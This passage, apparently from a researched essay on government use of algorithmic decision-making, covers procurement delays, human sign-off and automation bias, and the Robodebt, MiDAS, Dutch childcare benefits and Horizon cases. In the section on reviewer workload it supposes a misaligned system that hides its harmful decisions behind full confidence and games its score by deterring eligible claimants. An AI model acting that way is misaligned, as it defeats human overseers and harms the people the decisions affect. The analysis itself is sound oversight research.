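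The firms that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both the state and private customers, so protests in China may have helped fund improvements by prompting the contracts. An elected government that drops a system after protests also reduces the demand for better versions of it.

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes some of this software worse. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so their data reveal less about their real views. Yang trained AI models to censor Chinese social media posts and found that they became less accurate after more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people speak more openly and their posts no longer resemble the ones the models learned from. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, though data from outside the censored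 system helped.

The two findings are compatible because the systems do different jobs. A camera can recognise a protester's face whatever she has written online, but software that predicts who is discontented works only if people reveal their discontent. A government that relied on such software could mistake silence for support, much as a police force judged by how few complaints it receives could mistake frightened residents for satisfied ones. Poor predictions would discourage a ruler from relying on the software only if he knew they were poor, and officials who fear punishment for bad news have little reason to tell him.

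## Do inertia and human sign-off keep power with people?

Agencies can be slow to change, and this bureaucratic inertia may delay handing authority to an AI system by years, even when leaders are keen and voters don't object. Once the system is in use, the rules often require human sign-off, meaning a person must approve its output before it takes effect. How far inertia and sign-off keep power with people depends on how long the delay lasts and how the approving official uses the time she has for each case.

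### Why agencies adopt software slowly

A government office that wants new software usually has to write down its requirements, invite bids, score them and be ready to defend its choice. A company that loses a bid for a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to rule, and the agency must usually wait for the ruling.

Budget rules can stop an office from spending money on AI even when it has some to spare. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that some federal agencies had cut staff but could not spend the leftover salary money on AI, which comes out of a separate budget for information technology. The benefits office in the earlier example might face the same problem. Ball also blames privacy rules and freedom-of-information laws, under which an official's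 questions to a chatbot may count as records the public can request.

Old computer systems cause further delay. Software that assesses benefit claims, for example, has to read records from the benefits office's existing database and write decisions back to it. The British government estimated that 28 per cent of its central departments' systems were outdated in 2024.

Staff and lawyers can also object. Federal offices in Germany generally need the consent of their staff councils before they introduce technology that monitors employees' performance, which may include software that logs every decision. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told local police that it would not accept reports written with AI. Prosecutors feared that officers would vouch for errors they had not noticed.

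Liability usually applies only after someone has been harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to an image of the thief. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people because of a facial recognition match alone.

These obstacles delay a technology more often than they stop it. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its rules and later resumed using the technology, and the government is now paying for more vans equipped with it.

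### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that such delays are typical. They expect AI to change society about as profoundly as electricity did, and about as gradually. They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives air traffic control as an example of how slow the last stage can be. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. They add that an AI system can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system.

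Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 cases where predictions were used to make decisions about individuals, such as who will reoffend or which child is at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is safety, since complicated models are hard to test under all the conditions they will meet.

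This evidence counts against the premise that agencies will deploy powerful optimisers in important work, at least in the near term. It is weaker evidence about who has real authority, because a system can have authority without being a powerful optimiser. A simple formula can settle thousands of bail decisions if judges follow it, and Germany's tax software reached level 4 by applying fixed rules.

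Officials can also use AI that their agency hasn't adopted. Ball said that the young government staffers he knew all asked chatbots for advice, often through personal accounts, and that some used them to draft statutes. Procurement rules can't delay the use of personal accounts, and an auditor would have trouble finding out how much of a statute came from a chatbot. Such use may still be light. Narayanan's slides on the essay cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, although many people had tried it. That estimate is now old, and it covers workers in general, not just officials.

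Narayanan and Kapoor also want the obstacles to stay. In their guide, they call the theory "as much a prescription as a prediction". A government that sets out to remove the obstacles is ignoring their advice, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will fail. The argument is therefore strongest for obstacles that leaders can't easily remove, such as old databases, and weaker for those that a new law or order can remove.

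### Legal limits in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed limits on police use of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned software that predicts, purely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

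The Act's human oversight duty covers a wider range of "high-risk" uses, including many in policing, benefits, migration and the courts. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Two trained people must confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police from this requirement.

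Agencies don't have to meet the oversight duty yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to December 2027 for these uses. Even then, the duty may not cover software that chooses which streets to patrol, because the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers assessments of people and evidence, not of places.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Governments can make exceptions by law, and police work comes under a separate directive with a similar rule.

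Rules that restrict only "solely" automated decisions leave a loophole, according to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). An agency can have an employee approve whatever the software proposes and then claim that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even if a person signs the letter refusing the loan. Britain, by contrast, passed an Act in 2025 that lets organisations fully automate most decisions, provided that people can obtain a human review afterwards.

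In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued rules for high-impact federal uses of AI in April 2025. Agencies had a year to put safeguards in place, including testing, monitoring, training for the staff who oversee a system, and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, but the agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement that would seriously obstruct important work. The rules are a White House instruction, not a statute, so a president can withdraw them without asking Congress.

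### Slowness protects bad systems too

An official trying to remove a faulty system faces many of the same obstacles as an official trying to introduce a good one. She may need a new contract, a new budget and a way to export the old system's records.

Chicago's experience shows how long this can take. In 2013 its police began to use a list of 426 people whom software had rated as most likely to be involved in a shooting. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, compared these people with similar people who were not on the list, and found that being on it made no detectable difference to a person's chance of becoming the victim of a shooting. They published this result in 2016, but the department went on scoring people, and by 2017 it had scores for almost 400,000. It stopped using the scores only in November 2019.

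Leaders determined to move fast can override many of the obstacles. In March 2025 President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many federal agencies, which would give their unions less say over new technology, though the unions challenged him in court. DOGE put its own engineers to work inside departments without waiting for the usual process of buying a new system. Inertia is therefore least reliable when political pressure is strongest, which is also when leaders are most likely to choose an AI system's goal hastily.

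### Officials who ignore the software

A system that gets through procurement may still have little effect. RAND's researchers found that Chicago's commanders received hardly any guidance on what to do with the list, and that senior officers paid the trial little attention. The list was meant to help prevent shootings, but it had almost no real authority in that role. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and the researchers suspected that detectives had instead used it to look for suspects.

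Judges also tend to follow software less over time. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied Kentucky's 2011 bail reform using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed the bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and over the following years the judges returned to their old habits. This is compatible with Albright's finding of greater leniency, because Albright's finding concerns defendants near a risk threshold, while Stevenson followed the whole system over time.

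Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, another economist, found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for some serious offences. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The Virginia judges often departed from the risk scores to be lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so a judge who cared only about preventing crime would have followed the scores. But judges have long regarded the young as less to blame for what they do, and in these cases their discretion let them take account of blame, which the scores did not measure.

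People can ignore a system without checking it, as the bail judges showed when they overruled an algorithm and did worse as a result. Better evidence of checking comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline see a computer-generated risk score for each call. A fault made the software show some wrong scores. Researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow the wrong ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could do this because they had other information about the family and time to consider it.

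In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tools' advice with their own judgment, some avoided the tools, and few deferred to them. Interviews may understate deference, though, because an official who has stopped questioning a tool may sincerely believe she is using her own judgment.

### Officials who agree too easily

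Observers of six live facial recognition trials in London in 2018 and 2019 were able to check how well officers caught the software's mistakes. The software produced 42 matches that officers could assess. They rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of the 30 known errors. Human review was useful, but it let through almost half of the mistakes, even though comparing two faces is an unusually simple check.

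Agreement of this kind may be automation bias, or officials may be just as ready to accept a colleague's mistake. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested these explanations. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and two larger experiments gave the same result. Participants may still have followed bad advice from either source.

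The second Dutch experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. The researchers varied whether the teacher with the low prediction came from an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when the teacher was from the minority, whether it came from a machine or a person. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had recently been in the news, and the researchers suspect that it had made officials more careful. If they are right, a scandal can improve human sign-off, but it is not known how long the improvement lasts.

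Dutch police officers are also selective about which AI recommendations they follow. Friso Selten and colleagues showed officers recommendations from a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system, varying whether each one agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition. Explanations made no detectable difference to their trust.

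Selective adherence would stop a system from sending officers somewhere they thought absurd, but it would do little to stop errors that matched their prejudices or made their work easier. The patrol planner that avoids drug dealing, for example, would send officers away from difficult and dangerous work, and many of them might find that sensible.

Language models may make errors harder to spot, because they can write a fluent case for a wrong answer. In a small trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in how to use AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The researchers planted errors in the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial had no group without advice, and its results may not apply to benefits officers, but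 it suggests that a training course alone does not make people reliable overseers.

### Seconds per case

How well an official checks a system also depends on her workload. Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office works seven hours a day and needs ten minutes to read a file properly, so she can read 42 files a day. If the software gets one case in 20 wrong, those files will contain about two errors. Suppose she finds both. When the office sends her more than 42 cases in a day, she reads 42 and signs the rest without reading them.

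| Cases a day | Average time per case | Wrong decisions | Errors she finds | Errors she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 minutes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 420 | 1 minute | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| 4,200 | 6 seconds | 210 | 2 | 208 |

The reviewer finds two errors a day however many cases she signs. The office would need ten reviewers to find all the errors among 420 cases, and it probably bought the software to avoid paying them. The more hours staff spend checking cases, the less the software saves. Hindi (2025) reports Green's observation that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

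Six seconds is a plausible figure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at Cigna, a private American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims that a computer had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The clinicians in the WISeR trial would offer patients little protection if they worked nearly that fast.

An office can use a reviewer's time better by having the software flag the cases where its confidence is lowest. If the 42 flagged cases out of 420 contained half of the errors, the reviewer would find about ten errors instead of two. Flagging helps catch ordinary mistakes, such as a misread date, but is much less useful against a misaligned system, which may report full confidence in the harmful decisions because those decisions raise its score.

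Giving officials more time per case would not solve that problem either, because over-optimisation is often visible only across many cases. Suppose software drafts letters to claimants and has learned that asking for one more document makes some people give up. Each request looks reasonable, so a careful official could approve them all. To see the harm, she would need to know how many eligible people had stopped replying, which no single file shows.

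### When sign-off gives false comfort

Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most people can't do what the policies require. He argues that the policies can therefore make matters worse. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool by promising that a person will have the final say. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had neither the time nor the information to stop it. The match that led to Robert Williams's arrest, for example, came with a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Police arrested him anyway, and the software's defenders could then say that the detectives had misused it.

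Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. A police force buying facial recognition might have to report how many false matches its officers catch in a test, as observers did in London.

The strength of his argument depends on what the agency would do without sign-off. If it would run the same software with no reviewer, even a hurried official helps, because she catches a few errors. If it would not run the software at all, the promise of sign-off may have done more harm than the reviewer can undo. Police facial recognition in Britain is probably an example of the second case, at least in part, since the public support that the Home Office found was for a system in which an officer reviews the results.

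### Which levels sign-off prevents

Sign-off rules keep many agencies from openly adopting level 4 for decisions that could harm a particular person. Refusals in WISeR and in Canada's visa system, for example, still need a person. The rules do much less to stop a level 2 system from deciding most cases in practice. A reviewer with one minute per case can legally say no, but the software has most of the real authority. At level 3 the reviewer does not have to look at the case, and at level 1 there is often nothing to sign.

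Level 5 is different because there are few enough decisions for people to examine them properly. A police chief could never read every patrol roster, but she could spend a week deciding how much weight to give burglaries relative to complaints, and that decision would shape every roster for a year. Most existing rules were not written for such decisions. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, but a change in the weights is not about anyone in particular. A rule that no change in a system's objective takes effect until a named person has examined it would use her time far better than requiring her signature on each case, provided the system proposed changes rarely enough for her to examine each one.

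## What happened when governments let software decide?

Human sign-off protects people only where an agency keeps it. In the 2010s, Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands let software take over part of the search for people who had been overpaid benefits, and each wrongly accused tens of thousands of people or more. Inquiries, courts and auditors later worked out what the software had decided, who had objected, and how long the objections took to have any effect.

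### Robodebt

In Australia, income support depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings as they go, while employers report totals to the tax office that may cover a whole year. Staff at the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, used to investigate the 20,000 or so most suspicious mismatches each year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

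Robodebt, as people came to call it, replaced most of this work with a calculation. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview. The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget as the largest part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. DHS planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years, as follows:

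1. Software compared the earnings that the employer had reported with those that the recipient had reported.
2. If they differed, it sent the recipient a letter asking her to explain the difference online.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
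4. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit she had received, the software recorded a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.
5. DHS took the money from her current benefits or her tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

An example with invented figures shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above $200 that fortnight. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full benefit for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

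| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| What she earned, according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due, according to the average | None claimed | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The software calculates that she owes 13 × $400, or $5,200, and the penalty raises this to $5,720, although she owes nothing. If she goes online and truthfully confirms that she earned $26,000, she still gets the debt. To clear the debt, she needs payslips that may be five years old, but DHS's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

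Averaging works for people whose earnings hardly vary. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the commission, points out that many recipients don't have steady earnings. Students' earnings are especially likely to be uneven, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

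No official had to look at a case before the software recorded a debt. Only the recipient could object in time, so Robodebt was at level 3 for people who saw the letter and level 4 for everyone else. The second group was large. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact during the 2015 trials, and DHS wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system.

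In the 2015 trials, staff applied the same faulty rule without the online system. Automation let DHS apply it to far more cases. From September 2016 DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year.

Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Under those measures, a false debt counted as much as a real one. DHS also left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. This made objecting harder, much as the longer complaint form did in the earlier police example. Managers chose the measures and the letter, and the software only did the calculation.

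#### Five years of warnings

The earliest warnings appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people the royal commission referred for investigation. In October 2014 DHS described its idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled benefits policy. One DSS official later testified that she found the idea laughable, and another that it made him want to swear, but neither told DHS. On 7 November David Mason, a policy official at DSS, wrote to a colleague that the method was "flawed" because the law requires earnings to be assessed by the fortnight. He could not see how the government would defend such debts in court. A DSS lawyer reached a similar conclusion, in a single sentence, on 18 December.

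DHS had meanwhile tested averaging on its own records. In a sample from one financial year, 94 per cent of cases produced a debt. Across all three years, averaging increased the debts by about 13 per cent, an error that looked like an improvement to an agency seeking savings.

In February 2015 DHS told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By March the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official, had intentionally misled DSS while the proposal was being prepared.

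Several outside checks then failed. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled him, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission also found. He reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging in all the others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody had it finalised.

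Federal Court cases succeeded where these had failed, because the government could not ignore a public ruling. Two recipients sued in 2019. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, and on 19 November, just over five years after Mason's email, it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

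#### Refunds and compensation

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Estimates of how many people the scheme affected depend on what is counted. *Accountability and justice*, a call for a royal commission, estimates that about 433,000 people received illegitimate debts, while the University of Sydney (2023) reports 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people.

A class action brought A$112 million more, but the claimants settled before the royal commission uncovered what officials knew. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). Payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be tax-free under planned legislation (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).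 The company that financed the lawsuit was still disputing its share in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This appears to include A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, much of which the government was never entitled to collect. Even so, the scheme lost money when it was supposed to save it. Withnell and Wilson are unlikely to be tried for their conduct because the strongest evidence against them is inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

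### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency adopted its software after critics said the agency was too lenient. Michigan Public (2011) reported that the state's auditor estimated the agency had cost taxpayers $260 million by missing overpayments and fraud during the recession. The agency disputed the findings. The audit included no equally prominent figure for how many honest people the agency might accuse by mistake.

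The agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A federal appeals court described the process in 2019, based on the account of claimants who had sued. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, and when it found a mismatch it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer checked. The questions included whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, or chose an answer that the system treated as an admission, MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over three months, which could produce false mismatches much as Robodebt did.

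This was level 4, and the consequences were harsher than in Australia. Claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Claimants could appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline.

The state reviewed a large group of the automatic findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called the error rate "outrageous" and demanded a review of every case and an audit of the fund that received the agency's penalties, according to Michigan Public (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 other cases from the same period, apparently ones in which staff had usually played some part. The agency had reversed 47.5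 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, which is still a very poor record. Staff involvement may have prevented many errors, although the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

It is unclear when someone inside the agency first warned about MiDAS. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and a Detroit newspaper published a long investigation that July. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August, probably because of this pressure.

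The system wrongly flagged about 40,000 people, according to Bridge Michigan. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. Replacing the software took much longer than switching off its worst function. The agency chose a supplier for a new system only in late 2022, and its director expected the change to take two years. Auditors also found that the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, which meant it checked too few people.

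### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits to about 583,000 households, according to a July 2020 report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority. It pays in advance and checks afterwards. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had exploited this to claim benefits for people who did not live in the Netherlands. Politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud, and the government expected the extra checks to pay for themselves.

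From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, so it could repeat their prejudices. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without learning why the model had selected them. The model's indicators included whether the applicant was Dutch and how long ago she had received her citizen service number, according to a letter from the government to parliament. Immigrants receive this number when they arrive, so the second indicator could identify them even without a record of nationality.

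The model had level 4 authority over one step, choosing whom to check. Officials made the later decisions, which caused most of the harm. They could demand a whole year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the fees, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The tax office also investigated all the customers of some childcare agencies together, which didn't require a model. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm would have happened without the software.

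Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the office often did not answer. Some parents lost their homes or jobs.

People inside and outside the tax office noticed part of the problem early. In late 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven saw that a tax official had listed parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, according to NL Times. The data protection authority asked about this in 2017, and the tax office denied using second nationality to select people for checks. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, concluded in a memo that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

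Journalists kept covering the subject, and members of parliament demanded answers after new reports in May 2019, according to Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that the tax office's handling of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in 2018 the office still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted four years earlier. The tax office has not used the model since July 2020, according to another letter from the Dutch government (2021). A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

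The government pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 parents. The data protection authority also fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Because taxpayers paid both fines, the fines probably did little to deter individual officials.

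### Courts that trusted the computer

Software can also gain authority because courts assume that it works. The British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon to track the money in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, the person who ran the branch. Horizon only supplied information, so it was at level 1. But according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on its records.

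Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, said it thought the rule could make sound prosecutions fail on technical grounds. The Post Office had also argued against the rule. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters had to produce that evidence, but the Post Office and its supplier held the records that could have helped them. Robodebt similarly left recipients to disprove a calculation they could not see.

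Claimants who sued the Post Office in 2016 later proved in the High Court that Horizon's errors had caused false shortfalls, and Parliament cleared hundreds of people at once in 2024. The UK government attributes the wrongful convictions to the failure to investigate and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption about computer evidence could not stop a party from misleading a court. It accepts that a change might help defendants challenge such evidence, and it asked for views on reform in early 2025. The presumption was still in force later that year, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

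### From first warning to halt

The table compares the three benefits cases. The dates show when each agency stopped the disputed practice, often years before victims received compensation.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Savings from recovered benefits | Fraud and overpayments that the agency had missed | Fraud, with checks that paid for themselves |
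| Level | 3 for people who saw the letter; 4 for others | 4 | 4 for choosing whom to check |
| People harmed | About 433,000 to 526,000 | About 40,000 | Tens of thousands of parents |
| In use | 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | 2013 to July 2020 |
| First documented warning | Internal email, November 2014 | Lawsuit, April 2015 | Internal memo, March 2017 |
| Time from warning to halt | 5 years | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
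| What stopped it | A court case | Probably a lawsuit and the press | Press, parliament and a regulator |
| Redress | Refunds and two settlements | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |

Michigan looks by far the fastest, but this is partly because less is known about it. Investigators who can demand internal emails, as two Australian inquiries could, find earlier warnings, which makes the measured delay longer. Michigan's four months are counted from a public lawsuit, when MiDAS had already been running for a year and a half. Dutch investigators may also have missed warnings from before 2017, and Palmen's memo was about the treatment of parents, not the model. Time in use is less sensitive to these differences, and it was about two years in Michigan, four in Australia and seven in the Netherlands.

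Officials in Australia and the Netherlands objected clearly in writing, but their agencies carried on until outsiders forced a change. Elections played little direct part. Robodebt had stopped two and a half years before Australia's government changed in 2022. That change led to the royal commission, which was an election promise according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the Netherlands, the same prime minister and four parties formed the next government.

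These cases are good evidence for one premise of Christiano's argument, that agencies will give software real authority over important decisions. Agencies did so even with crude systems, to meet targets for saving money or catching fraud. The cases are much weaker evidence about optimising systems. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the Dutch model ranked applications. None of them searched for new ways to raise more money or resisted correction. Officials did resist correction, because they wanted the savings or didn't want to admit a mistake. Each system stopped once its government decided to stop it, but a more capable system might be harder to stop.

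These cases also can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because inquiries examine only failures that somebody has discovered. The record leaves out harmful systems that nobody has noticed, which would make it look worse, and the time those systems go uncorrected is still growing. It also leaves out most faults that staff corrected within a week, which would make it look better, because such faults rarely lead to an inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could examine a sample of all systems, including those that had caused no scandal.

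Even when a regulator is checking, as in the Netherlands, the number of unlawful systems can remain in dispute. The Dutch data protection authority's annual report for 2023 found that "very little has changed" since the benefits scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The authority later examined the tax office's current algorithms and had serious doubts about the legality of roughly half of them. The tax office considers that conclusion exaggerated, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), and the authority did not formally find that the algorithms broke the law.

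## Are armed forces under the same restraints?

Courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually stopped the faulty benefits systems in Australia and the Netherlands, but they have less influence over armed forces, partly because much of the evidence is secret. An army that suspends a system to check it for errors may also lose ground to an enemy, and some military decisions are made too fast for anyone to review. But commanders need to know what their units will do, so they have reason to distrust a weapon that might not follow orders.

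The speed of some attacks justifies some automation. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away will hit in 67 seconds. US Navy ships have therefore carried Phalanx guns for decades. Once the crew switches a Phalanx to automatic, it can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. This is level 3, because the crew can stop the gun but doesn't have to approve each shot.

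The Patriot air-defence system is also highly automated. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained the crews to trust the software. The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for trusting software in a planned air strike on a building, since officers may have hours or days to check the target.

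### A race to drop human review

Rivalry can lead two states to give up human review even if both would rather keep it. Suppose each must decide whether to have a person approve every drone strike. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps review** | 10 | 0 |
| **Drops review** | 8 | 5 |

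The best outcome is for both states to keep review, because that makes an accidental war less likely. If only one state drops review, it gains a speed advantage too small to make up for the extra danger, and the other state may lose the war.

A state that is sure its rival will keep review should therefore keep it too. If it is unsure, let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps review. Keeping review is worth 10*p* on average and dropping it is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so the state should keep review only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A 30 per cent chance that the rival will drop review is enough to make the state drop it too. The rival reasons in the same way, so each state has to worry that the other will drop review out of fear, even if the other would prefer that both keep it.

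Verification makes it safer to keep review. Suppose each state has a probability *v* of catching the other dropping review early enough to drop it as well. Keeping review is then worth 10*p* + 5*v*(1 − *p*), because a state that catches its rival gets 5 instead of 0. Dropping it is worth (8 − 3*v*)*p* + 5(1 − *p*), because a state that is caught gets 5 instead of 8. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a state needs to be only 42 per cent confident that its rival will keep review. If they catch 80 per cent, it needs to be only 19 per cent confident.

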